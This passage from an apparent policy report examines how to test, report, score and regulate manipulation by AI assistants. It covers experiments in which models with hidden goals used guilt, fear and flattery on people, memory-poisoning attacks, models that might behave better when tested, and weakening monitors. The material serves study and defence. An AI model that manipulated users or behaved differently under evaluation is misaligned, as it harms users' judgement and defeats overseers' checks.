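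Ethics practice is better at finding cases like the lonely user. Impact assessors consider whom a product might hurt and how badly, review boards can demand changes to a plan, and people who are consulted can say what they would object to. The makers of a companion app might learn from bereaved users that being made to feel guilty about logging off troubles them more than anything else the app does. But these methods produce opinions and recommendations, and a company can't repeat a consultation after every update to see whether its assistant has got worse.

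Akbulut and colleagues drew on both security and ethics practice. They consulted independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics to choose eight manipulative tactics, then provoked and counted those tactics much as a red team would. An ethics board at Google DeepMind, where they work, supervised the experiments. Ethics practice therefore helped shape what the researchers tested for. It also limited how aggressive the experiments could be, because the researchers couldn't do their participants real harm.

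### A test on 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies. They ran one study on each of three topics (public policy, investment and health supplements) in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the British policy study, they might rate how far they agreed that the police should use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they chose between a stronger supplement and a gentler one.

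About a third of the participants, the control group, then read cards with arguments for one side. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. In about half of these conversations, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. In the rest, they specified no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

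An AI judge checked every reply from the policy studies for the eight tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group.

The next table covers people who initially opposed the side that the cards or the model supported. It shows the share who switched to that side, calculated from the researchers' counts.

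| Subject | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy studies, the share of replies that contained a tactic more than tripled when the model was told to manipulate. But the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The finance studies showed no significant difference on this measure either. In the health studies, the same instruction raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, and without it the model did no better than the cards.

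More manipulation therefore didn't consistently change more minds. The researchers had checked their AI judge only on policy, so they counted tactics only in the policy studies. We don't know how often the model used them in conversations about health.

Participants' actions changed less than their opinions. In the finance studies, 52% of the people who read cards invested a small bonus in their chosen strategy, compared with 60% of those whose model had only a hidden goal and 62% of those whose model also had instructions to manipulate. In the policy and health studies, the model made no significant difference to what people did with their money.

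King (2026) notes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's own summary, that the model was least effective on health. This is weak evidence that people are hard to manipulate about their health, because the health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, changed more minds than the other cards did and so set a higher baseline for the model. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

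Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, for example, they were more likely to act on their final view, even though fewer of them had strengthened it. These comparisons combine the card readers with the people who talked to the model, so they don't show that the AI itself had a different effect in India. Still, a company that tests an assistant only on Americans can't assume that the results hold elsewhere.

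### Conduct and effects

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's *propensity*, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, from its *efficacy*, which is how much an interaction with it changes people's beliefs or actions. A provider could write a rule about either. A rule about propensity might ban replies that use guilt to influence a purchase, while one about efficacy might bar the assistant from moving people's opinions more than a set of written arguments does.

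These rules will flag different systems. An assistant that puts people off with clumsy appeals to guilt breaks the rule about conduct but not the one about effects. Such assistants may well exist. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less movement towards the model's side, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to cast doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt when people were already resisting.

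An honest assistant could fail a rule that looked only at effects, because the efficacy measure counts everyone who changed their mind, including people who accepted a good argument. An assistant that persuaded many smokers to quit by giving them accurate information would fail such a rule.

A rule against particular tactics may also miss a hidden aim. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary problems with four possible answers, one good and three harmful. The problems were either financial, such as which product to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three assistants. The first tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim and a list of psychological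 tactics.

On money problems, people moved to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the helpful assistant, 61.4% with the assistant that had a hidden aim, and 59.6% with the one that had both the hidden aim and the list of tactics. On emotional problems, the figures were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. Adding the list of tactics made no significant difference to these rates. For money problems, the paper's abstract gives different figures, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the hidden aim, but the gap is still large.

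The assistant without the list may have used tactics of its own, so the experiment doesn't show that a hidden aim works without tactics. But it suggests that a provider can't make an assistant safe just by removing instructions to use particular tactics. The provider also needs to look for the hidden aim itself, as in the hidden-sponsor test.

Rules about conduct are more practical for everyday testing because a provider can check replies against them without recruiting thousands of people for every update. Experiments on effects are still necessary because they show which tactics are worth forbidding and can reveal that an assistant changes people's choices in ways the rules don't cover.

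### Low stakes

Both experiments protected their participants, which makes the results harder to apply to real life. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities, and told everyone the truth afterwards. Participants could lose at most a bonus of a few pounds or dollars. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions and excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress. Excluding them was right, but a manipulative assistant may hurt those people most.

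Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. A participant may move an imaginary £1,000 into a risky fund because a chatbot made it sound exciting, but be far more careful with her own savings. But a man whose marriage is ending may rely on an assistant in a way no paid participant would. King cautions that behaviour in these studies doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. She says Google DeepMind is exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs. It also plans to study audio, video and images, as well as AI agents.

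### Who should be the judge

Users are bad at noticing when an assistant manipulates them. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with an assistant. Its script included flattery, promotion of particular brands and other manipulative tactics, and participants could flag any reply that looked suspicious. Four in five flagged none of the manipulative replies. When participants got no warning, they followed the assistant's manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time.

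People who notice manipulation don't necessarily resist it. Participants flagged 14% of the replies in which the assistant posed as human, more than any other kind, yet they followed 73.3% of the recommendations in those replies. One kind of warning, which appeared at the moment of manipulation and asked for no written response, reduced compliance to 53.7% without a corresponding rise in flagging. A provider that counts complaints will therefore miss most of the manipulation and could overlook a defence that works.

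User satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether a system manipulates. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, 76% to 87% of people found the manipulative assistants helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the assistant designed to help.

An AI judge can read far more conversations than people can, but it is reliable only in clear cases. Akbulut and colleagues checked theirs on examples labelled by outside experts, and it was right 94.8% of the time. When they tried it on difficult examples and compared it with ordinary people working from written definitions, its accuracy fell to 57.3%.

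The judge may not be the only reason for that. The researchers asked experts to label a few of the difficult examples and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level. The experts agreed with the AI judge only slightly more than chance would produce (0.15), and with the ordinary people no more than chance (−0.046). A judge's accuracy doesn't mean much when humans can't agree on the right answer.

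The difficult examples also came from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so they can show how often the judge raises false alarms but not how much subtle manipulation it misses. The 8.8% figure is therefore less precise than it looks, though the large gap between it and 30.3% is probably real, since the same judge produced both.

However accurate a judge is, it finds only the tactics it has been told to look for. The eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues counted don't include flattery. When Sabour and colleagues gave an assistant a list of tactics, it most often tried to make people feel good, doing so in 46% of its replies on emotional problems and 30% of those on money. It tried guilt in only 5% and 2%. A judge using the eight-tactic list might have cleared many of the replies that made people feel good.

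A provider can reduce these problems by asking its judge narrower questions. For example, "Does this reply state a deadline that isn't on the price list?" leaves much less room for disagreement than "Is this reply manipulative?" Narrow questions will miss some manipulation, so people should still read a sample of the conversations that the judge has passed.

### Benchmarks and simulated users

Benchmarks are much cheaper than experiments on people. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to try to provoke six kinds of behaviour: promoting the model's maker, faking friendship to keep the user, dishonestly reinforcing the user's beliefs, posing as human, producing harmful material, and changing a text's meaning when summarising or rewriting it. Three AI judges assessed the replies of 14 models.

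On average, the models showed the behaviour in 48% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 30%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 61%. Changes of meaning were the most common problem, at 79%, and dishonest agreement the least common, at 13%. The researchers designed the prompts to provoke the behaviour, so these figures don't show how often it occurs in ordinary conversations. The average also includes harmful material, such as advice on committing crimes, which needn't manipulate the person who asks for it.

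Kran and colleagues found signs that a judge model may be biased toward models from the same company. The Gemini judge flagged less brand promotion in Gemini models than the GPT and Claude judges did. A provider that uses its own model to evaluate its assistant should therefore add a judge from another company.

A benchmark score also goes out of date quickly. DarkBench, published in March 2025, measured a rate of only 16% for dishonest agreement in GPT-4o. The following month, OpenAI released its sycophantic update to the model. The score described an earlier version, so tests for manipulation need to follow the security practice of retesting after every change.

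Later benchmarks add detail and longer conversations. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) contains 401 examples in seven categories of harm. Each example has a safe response, an unsafe response and notes from experts. These pairs could help check an AI judge. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 scenarios. In each, an assistant with a hidden objective has a four-turn conversation with GPT-4o, which plays a user with a particular personality and weaknesses. A version of GPT-4o then scores the assistant from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics, for a maximum total of 150.

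Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower despite being one of the most capable, so capable models aren't necessarily manipulative. In the 13,000 conversations, the assistants never flatly denied facts and mostly relied on subtler tactics, such as flattering feedback. Invented facts and false claims of authority were rare, but each extra point on these tactics was associated with an especially large drop in the simulated user's resistance. A provider that prioritized tactics by frequency would address these last.

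Yue and colleagues also instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy. Its scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependence each fell by more than a point, but its scores for some milder tactics, including obfuscation, rose. A team that retested only the tactics it had tried to reduce would have missed the increase.

Simulated users may not react as people do. In *CogManip*, emotional blackmail was the tactic most strongly linked to a loss of resistance (a correlation of −0.81), whereas Akbulut and colleagues found that guilt and fear were associated with less influence on real people. The two studies measured different things, but perhaps a language model playing a user gives in to guilt that would make a real person resist. The correlation may also be inflated because it comes from averages over many conversations and the same AI judge scored both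 variables.

Akbulut and colleagues also tried simulated users. With them, the judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies when the researchers told Gemini to manipulate and 22.3% when it had only the hidden goal. Both rates were more than double those with real people, so simulated users are useful for finding failures but not for estimating how often real users will encounter them. The judge also found tactics in 1.9% of replies when the model was asked only to help someone decide. Either the model occasionally manipulates without a hidden goal, or the judge sometimes makes mistakes.

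Methods for provoking failures also need testing. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives its simulated users a personality and a hidden adversarial goal. The researchers ran part of the benchmark with and without the adversarial instructions to see whether they helped. The share of failures found was 39.8% with the instructions and 35.9% without them, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3.7 to 12 percentage points, so the instructions may have made no difference.

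### How many clean replies are enough?

Suppose a provider wants to show that its assistant almost never manipulates anyone. Let *p* be the share of its replies that are manipulative, and assume that the replies are independent of each other. The chance that *n* replies in a row are all clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, the tester needs enough clean replies to bring that chance down to 5%:

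(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

If a test finds no failures in *n* replies, the failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean replies, with no failures | Rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A model that answered 660 prompts, the number in DarkBench, without manipulating could still manipulate in about one of every 220 replies to similar prompts. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 replies with no manipulation. If one reply is manipulative, the number needed rises to about 474,000.

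Even if only 1 in 100,000 replies were manipulative, a popular assistant would produce many of them. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each received one reply a week, 12,000 of those replies would be manipulative.

Experiments on people are far too small to detect failures this rare. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, about 6,800 of the participants talked to the model for at least five exchanges each. That gives roughly 34,000 replies, about a ninth of the number needed. A tester would have to use simulated users, despite their faults, or examine real conversations after release.

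The judge's mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose it wrongly flags one clean reply in 100. Among 300,000 replies, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms, while an assistant that manipulated in 1 of every 100,000 replies would produce about three real cases. People would have to read all the flagged replies to find them. If the judge also missed half of the real cases, the tester would need 600,000 replies without a confirmed failure to support the same claim.

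Testers can detect manipulation with far fewer samples if they focus on the users a model is most likely to manipulate. Suppose a model manipulates only the most susceptible 2% of users, like the one Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained, and does so in one of every 1,000 replies to them. Its overall rate is then 1 in 50,000, and a tester who sampled all users would need about 150,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A tester who suspected the problem and role-played only vulnerable users would need about 3,000. Impact assessments and consultation can suggest which users to role-play.

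The 3/*n* rule also applies only to replies like the ones in the test. A seller who wants to corrupt an assistant keeps trying prompts until one works, so his chances are hard to estimate from 300,000 clean replies to ordinary questions. A provider should therefore report both the rate of manipulation in ordinary conversations and how long a skilled red team needs to make the assistant break its rules. Neither result can replace the other, since an assistant could resist every planted instruction and still flatter people unprompted.

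All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in normal use. If it recognised a test and behaved better during it, good results wouldn't carry over to real users. Monitoring the model after release might reveal the difference, but the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI misbehaviour are weakening.

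Someone also has to decide what rate of manipulation is low enough. A provider could reasonably treat any confirmed case of an invented deadline as a fault to fix, even if it can never prove that none remain. For praise or appeals to emotion, it might require each new version to do no worse than the last, though this would let a bad assistant stay bad. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which King describes as a way to track models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Most users would want a much lower threshold for an assistant that gives shopping advice, and DeepMind's wouldn't cover a companion app that makes people feel a little guilty every night.

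### Harm that builds up over months

The nightly guilt is also hard to test for because it builds up over many conversations. An AI companion that tells its user once that it missed her is not very alarming, but if it tells her so every evening for a year, she may start to feel obliged to spend her evenings with it. A judge who reads one conversation at a time could pass every one of them, and a conversation of four or five turns is too short to show the pattern.

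Short experiments would miss gradual manipulation. For example, suppose each conversation makes users 0.1 points more dependent on an AI assistant, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that scores have a standard deviation of about 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of one conversation, researchers would need about a million people in each of two groups. If the effect kept adding up, it would reach 10 points after 100 conversations, and about 100 people in each group would be enough.

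Real effects may not add up so neatly, since some fade between conversations. But a small study lasting months can detect effects that a very large 15-minute study would miss.

Such a study takes as long as the harm takes to develop. A company that replaces its model every few months would get its results after withdrawing the version it tested. It could save time by giving a test account a year of invented memories and observing how the assistant treats the user. This would show whether the assistant's behavior changes as the relationship gets longer, but not how the relationship affects a person.

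To find that out, a provider would have to follow real users after release, with their consent. It could give some of them a plainer version of the companion that, for example, says goodnight without adding how much it will miss them. After six months, it could compare how much time the two groups spend with friends, how easily they stop using the app when they want to, and whether they are glad they used it. Answers to the last question would be the least reliable, because many people in these experiments found manipulative assistants helpful.

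## Reporting, rating and repairing manipulation as a vulnerability

When outsiders find a flaw in software, they routinely report it privately to the company, which reproduces it, gives it an identifying number, rates its severity, fixes it and tells the public. Companies can handle manipulation by an AI assistant the same way, but they will be able to complete many more of these steps for a line that a seller planted in the assistant's memory than for flattery the assistant learned in training.

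### Getting a report accepted

Someone who notices manipulation must first find out where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that many researchers didn't know which channels existed, and that developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and having to give a name could deter someone whose evidence is a year of conversations with an AI companion.

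Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers and public registers. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone or something to violate "an explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition draws on a 2025 paper about AI flaw reporting, also led by Longpre. Because the policy can be implicit, a man could report that an assistant flattered his café plan even if the provider never wrote a rule against flattery. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would pass reports on to whoever needs them, and legal protection for people who test systems in good faith.

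Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The table shows where a report of manipulation would go under four companies' published rules.

| Company and date of rules | A seller plants text that changes the assistant's advice | The assistant flatters users or makes them dependent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Safety bounty, if the text reliably causes a harmful action or a data leak | Safety bounty, case by case, if there is a direct path to harm and a discrete fix |
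| Anthropic, May 2026 | An email address, if only the model's replies are affected | The same email address |
| Google, October 2025 | The feedback button in the product, if the problem is the content | The feedback button |
| Microsoft, 2024 | Responsible AI review, if only the output changes | No entry |

None of these rules lists sycophancy or emotional dependence as eligible for payment. The case-by-case clause in OpenAI (2026) comes closest. Anthropic excludes the content of its models' replies from its security bounty but asks people to report such problems by email, with enough detail to replicate them. A separate Anthropic page gives a different address for safety issues, which illustrates the confusion Longpre and colleagues describe.

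Google has a good reason to prefer its feedback button. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the button records the context and model version, which safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour. Sources disagree about what Google's bounty covers. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, while Longpre and colleagues say three of Google's four categories of prompt attack are in scope.

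AI companies sometimes pay for reports about a model's behaviour. In a private programme, OpenAI offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards. The company has defined the challenge in advance, so everyone knows what counts as success. A provider could do the same for manipulation. It could, for example, reward anyone who shows that a hidden sponsor can change the assistant's insurance recommendations. Flattery would need a narrower challenge, such as making the assistant raise its profit forecast for a café when the user says the plan is her own.

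A broad invitation to report manipulation could bring in more complaints than reviewers can read. For *Misalignment Bounty*, Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) asked the public for clear, reproducible examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. They received 295 submissions and awarded nine. Even conventional bounties are struggling with volume. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid.

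### Reproducing the behaviour

An engineer can often reproduce a software flaw by repeating the finder's steps. A language model may give a different answer each time, so the finder also has to report how often the behaviour appeared. For planted text that hijacks an agent, OpenAI requires the behaviour to occur at least 50% of the time.

That threshold saves reviewers time but works poorly for biased advice. In the earlier invented test, a hidden instruction changed the advice for about 90 travellers in every thousand, but the insurer still appeared in fewer than half of the replies. It would be better to require a clear difference between replies with and without the hidden instruction, over a stated number of attempts.

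A report should also describe the setting. Longpre and colleagues report that developers need to know the model's version and how the person accessed it, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. If the manipulation depends on what the assistant remembers about a user, she may not want to share the private conversations that would reveal it. The provider could let her share a summary of the relevant memories and load that summary into a test account.

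A behaviour may persist even when testers can no longer reproduce it. Microsoft could no longer reproduce some reported cases of memory poisoning, which may mean that its new protections were working or that the assistants had changed in other ways. An engineer who closes such a report should record which version she tested and how many times she tried to reproduce the behaviour.

### Giving it an identifier

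Publicly known software flaws usually get a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. The number lets a company, its customers and journalists check that they are talking about the same flaw.

OpenAI (2025) can assign these numbers for its own products, but only for flaws that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. Its policy excludes model behaviour and content. It also generally doesn't assign numbers to flaws on its own servers, so both rules would exclude manipulation by ChatGPT.

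MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has an identifier for memory poisoning, but it covers the technique, not individual cases, so two people who report the same model for flattery have no shared number to cite. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI vulnerabilities often involve probabilistic systems and lie outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify. A register could still number them without classifying them perfectly, but it would need to record the model version, date and behaviour, and link later reports to the first one.

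### Scoring a poisoned recommendation

Security teams often rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), published by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. Version 3.1 gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10, calculated from eight choices. If a seller plants a recommendation through a "Summarize with AI" button, a rater might record those choices as AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:R/S:C/C:N/I:L/A:N.

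| Code | Meaning | In this case | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV:N | Attack vector: network | The seller works over the internet | 0.85 |
| AC:L | Attack complexity: low | The trick needs no special conditions | 0.77 |
| PR:N | Privileges required: none | The seller needs no access to the user's account | 0.85 |
| UI:R | User interaction: required | The user has to click the button | 0.62 |
| S:C | Scope: changed | The effect spreads beyond the flawed component | Selects the formula |
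| C:N | Confidentiality impact: none | No private data leaks | 0 |
| I:L | Integrity impact: low | The seller alters some stored information | 0.22 |
| A:N | Availability impact: none | The assistant keeps working | 0 |

As Sophos, a security company, explains, the calculation goes through several sub-scores. The first combines the three kinds of impact:

1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.22

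Because the scope has changed, the impact score is

7.52 × (0.22 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.22 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 1.436.

The exploitability score, which reflects how easy the attack is, is

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.835.

The base score is then

1.08 × (1.436 + 2.835) ≈ 4.61.

CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the result is 4.7, which counts as medium.

Some of these choices are debatable. A rater who thought the effect stayed within the flawed component would mark the scope as unchanged and get 4.3. One who rated the integrity impact as high would get 7.4, which counts as high severity. But even that rating wouldn't record what happened to the user. According to Radical Notion's guide to the system, integrity refers to the trustworthiness of information, and availability to the loss of the affected component.

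The base score has no field for harm to a person's judgement. A planted line that leads a man to buy the wrong saucepan gets the same score as one that leads him to put his pension into cryptocurrency. The score also has no field for how long the influence lasted or whether he could have noticed it.

An organisation can adjust the score for its own circumstances. If a hospital marked the integrity of its information as especially important, the 4.7 would become 5.6. This is useful, but it reflects the hospital's needs and would be the same for a frightened patient and a sceptical doctor. The newer version 4 has six impact fields instead of three, but Sophos's list shows that they still cover only the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems.

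Flattery learned in training fits the scoring form even less well. The rater would have to say how the attacker reached the system, what privileges the attacker needed and whether a user had to help, but there was no attacker. If the rater filled in those fields anyway and marked no impact on data or systems, the score would be zero. Readers could take that to mean the flattery was harmless, so it would be better to leave the form blank.

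### Microsoft's separate scale

Microsoft (2023) introduced a severity scale for AI systems to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common framework. The scale covers some attacks that CVSS wasn't designed for, but its treatment of manipulated advice is surprising.

In the 2024 version of its severity ratings, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on her behalf, without her doing anything. If she has to click something, the rating drops to important. If the attacker can only influence what the assistant says, the flaw gets no severity rating. Microsoft calls it a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately under its Responsible AI principles.

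If a traveller clicks a link and a planted instruction then makes her assistant send her passport number to a stranger, the security scale rates the flaw as important. It doesn't rate the flaw if the instruction makes the assistant persuade her to buy a bad insurance policy, even though she may lose more money.

Microsoft's ratings also depend more on how the manipulation was introduced than on its effect. Microsoft rates tampering with training data as critical if the model's output is shown directly to other users. A seller who corrupted the training data to favour his insurance would therefore have caused a critical flaw, while one who got the same recommendation by planting a prompt would have caused a content issue. This makes some sense, because corrupted training can affect everyone who uses the model. But the genuine thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update also affected a great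 many people, and they don't count as tampering.

A scale for manipulation could record how many people the behaviour reached, what they stood to lose, how vulnerable they were and how easily they could detect and reverse the effect. It should probably report these separately, since Aydin's risk scores show how much a single number can hide.

### Why repairs don't stay put

The poisoned recommendation is fairly easy to repair. Once the assistant asks for confirmation before storing anything from a prefilled message, an engineer can click the same button and check that the memory stays unchanged.

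OpenAI's case-by-case clause covers flaws with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which someone reporting sycophancy usually can't supply because no single line of code makes an assistant flatter people. Kotsovinos and Flynn say that fixing content problems takes long-term safety training across the whole model. Such training may also change replies that were fine before. For example, an assistant trained to praise business plans less might become colder to a man whose business has just failed.

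A repair can replace one form of manipulation with another, as safety training sometimes did in experiments by Williams, Carroll and colleagues. The retest therefore has to include tactics nobody complained about. Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is faster than retraining, but it removes any improvements in the newer version.

Users may dislike a repair that removes manipulation they enjoyed, which rarely happens when a company closes an ordinary security hole. Someone who liked hearing that his ideas were brilliant, for example, will notice when the praise stops. If the provider judges the repair by user ratings, it may conclude that the repair made the assistant worse and undo it.

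OpenAI uses AI judges to find past conversations in which the user's mood worsened and to assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain it. The company uses mood only to decide where to look, and doesn't train its models to improve users' moods. This method could catch a model that pressures or confuses people, but it could miss successful flattery, which tends to improve a user's mood. OpenAI could also have the judges check conversations where the user became unusually enthusiastic about a risky plan.

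### What the routine still gains

A provider can keep a useful record even when a repair is imperfect. Suppose a user reports on 3 March that an assistant inflates profit forecasts for people's own business plans. A named engineer runs 500 matched pairs of conversations and finds an inflated forecast in 14% of them. After retraining, the rate falls to 3%, but the assistant omits the main risks more often. The engineer keeps the report open and sets a date for the next test.

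The record shows when the company learned of the problem, who was responsible and whether the repair worked, though the problem isn't solved. If the engineer leaves, her successor can repeat the test. When the company replaces the model, the new model has to pass a test based on the old report.

Treating manipulation as a vulnerability also benefits the people who report it. OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to acknowledge security reports within three business days, while a user who presses a feedback button may never learn whether anyone read her complaint. Extending the same service to serious reports of manipulation would cost money, but the companies already spend a good deal on outside security research. OpenAI now pays nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

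### Telling the public

Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it, so that attackers can't use it in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic both ask people who report flaws to wait before publishing them. Waiting makes sense for a new way to plant memories, but there is less reason for it when a model flatters people without any attacker involved. Users who knew about the flattery could start discounting the praise immediately.

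Secrecy is even harder to justify when the provider is the manipulator. If a researcher discovers that a company has told its assistant to favour a sponsor, waiting for the company's permission to publish would let the company decide whether the evidence becomes public. A disclosure policy for manipulation should therefore have a fixed deadline, after which the researcher can publish whether or not the company agrees.

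A public notice also has to let people find out whether they were affected. Microsoft's report on poisoned recommendations replaced the companies' names with labels such as "[financial blog]", so someone who had clicked that blog's button couldn't have used the report to find out. She would have had to inspect her assistant's memory.

The OECD's public incident monitor also lists the case, under the title *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026). According to the entry's AI-generated summary, over 50 companies were implicated, but Microsoft counted only 31. A public register is still worth having, but a person should check the entries before anyone uses them to count incidents.

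The closest thing to a security notice for behaviour without an attacker is quite new. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose such behaviour, and included six reports from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a process for staff to report safety issues internally.

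The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes the gap that the framework was meant to fill. A European code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but an incident involving OpenAI's agents on a German wiki fitted neither category. An update that makes a model flatter users could easily fall into the same gap. OpenAI's framework is voluntary, however, so the company can still decide which cases to disclose.

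### Taking the complaint to an ethics board

Ethics reviewers can consider harms that CVSS leaves out, and under Microsoft's scale, manipulated output already goes to a review based on ethical principles. Security and ethics work haven't always been so separate at Microsoft. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a forerunner of the scale for a working group of AETHER, the company's advisory body on AI and ethics.

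A case from the University of Zurich shows what an ethics board can do with a complaint about manipulation. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers there secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators complained to the university.

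According to the moderators' public account in April 2025, the university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher. It promised stricter scrutiny, including consultation with online communities before experiments on them. It declined to block publication, saying the study yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish.

The commission could consider consent, deception and possible trauma, even though nobody had broken into a computer or stolen data. It could also act against people who were running their own system as they intended, which a bug bounty is badly suited to do. But the moderators disagreed with the commission about the risks, and no measurement of harm was available to settle the disagreement. The remedy was a warning to a person, and there was no test of whether the next experiment would be better.

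The commission had also reviewed the project before it began. The moderators said the researchers later switched from arguments based on general values to arguments personalised for each user, without consulting the commission again. A security team would normally treat such a change as a new version that needs retesting. An ethics board could adopt that rule without using CVSS.

A company could also keep a single report open while both teams work on it. For example, when Microsoft's security staff pass a manipulated recommendation to the Responsible AI reviewers, the reviewers could decide how seriously it wronged the user while the report keeps the same number, owner and next test date.

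## Who answers for manipulation: law, company commitments and public oversight

A company is accountable for manipulation if a named party has to answer for it, that party has a standard to meet, someone checks whether it does, and failure has a consequence. Restaurant hygiene meets all four conditions. The owner's name is on the licence, the rules state how cold a fridge must be, an inspector measures the temperature, and the council can close the kitchen. Without inspections, customers would have to take the owner's word about the fridge, and an inspector who found it too warm could only complain if the council had no power to close the kitchen.

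The table applies this test to the main arrangements in December 2026. The EU fines are maximums, and the higher of the two figures applies.

| Arrangement | Who answers | Standard | Who checks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | The provider, or a business that uses the system | No manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm | National authorities and, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
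| EU rules for the most advanced models | The model's provider | Risk limits that the provider largely sets itself | The AI Office and outside evaluators | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| US consumer-protection law | Companies that deal with the public | No unfair or deceptive practices | Federal and state officials | Court orders, refunds and penalties |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | Google DeepMind | Its own measure of dangerous capability | Mainly Google DeepMind | None that an outsider can impose |
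| OpenAI's rules on persuasion | OpenAI | Its own policies | Mainly OpenAI | None that an outsider can impose |

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

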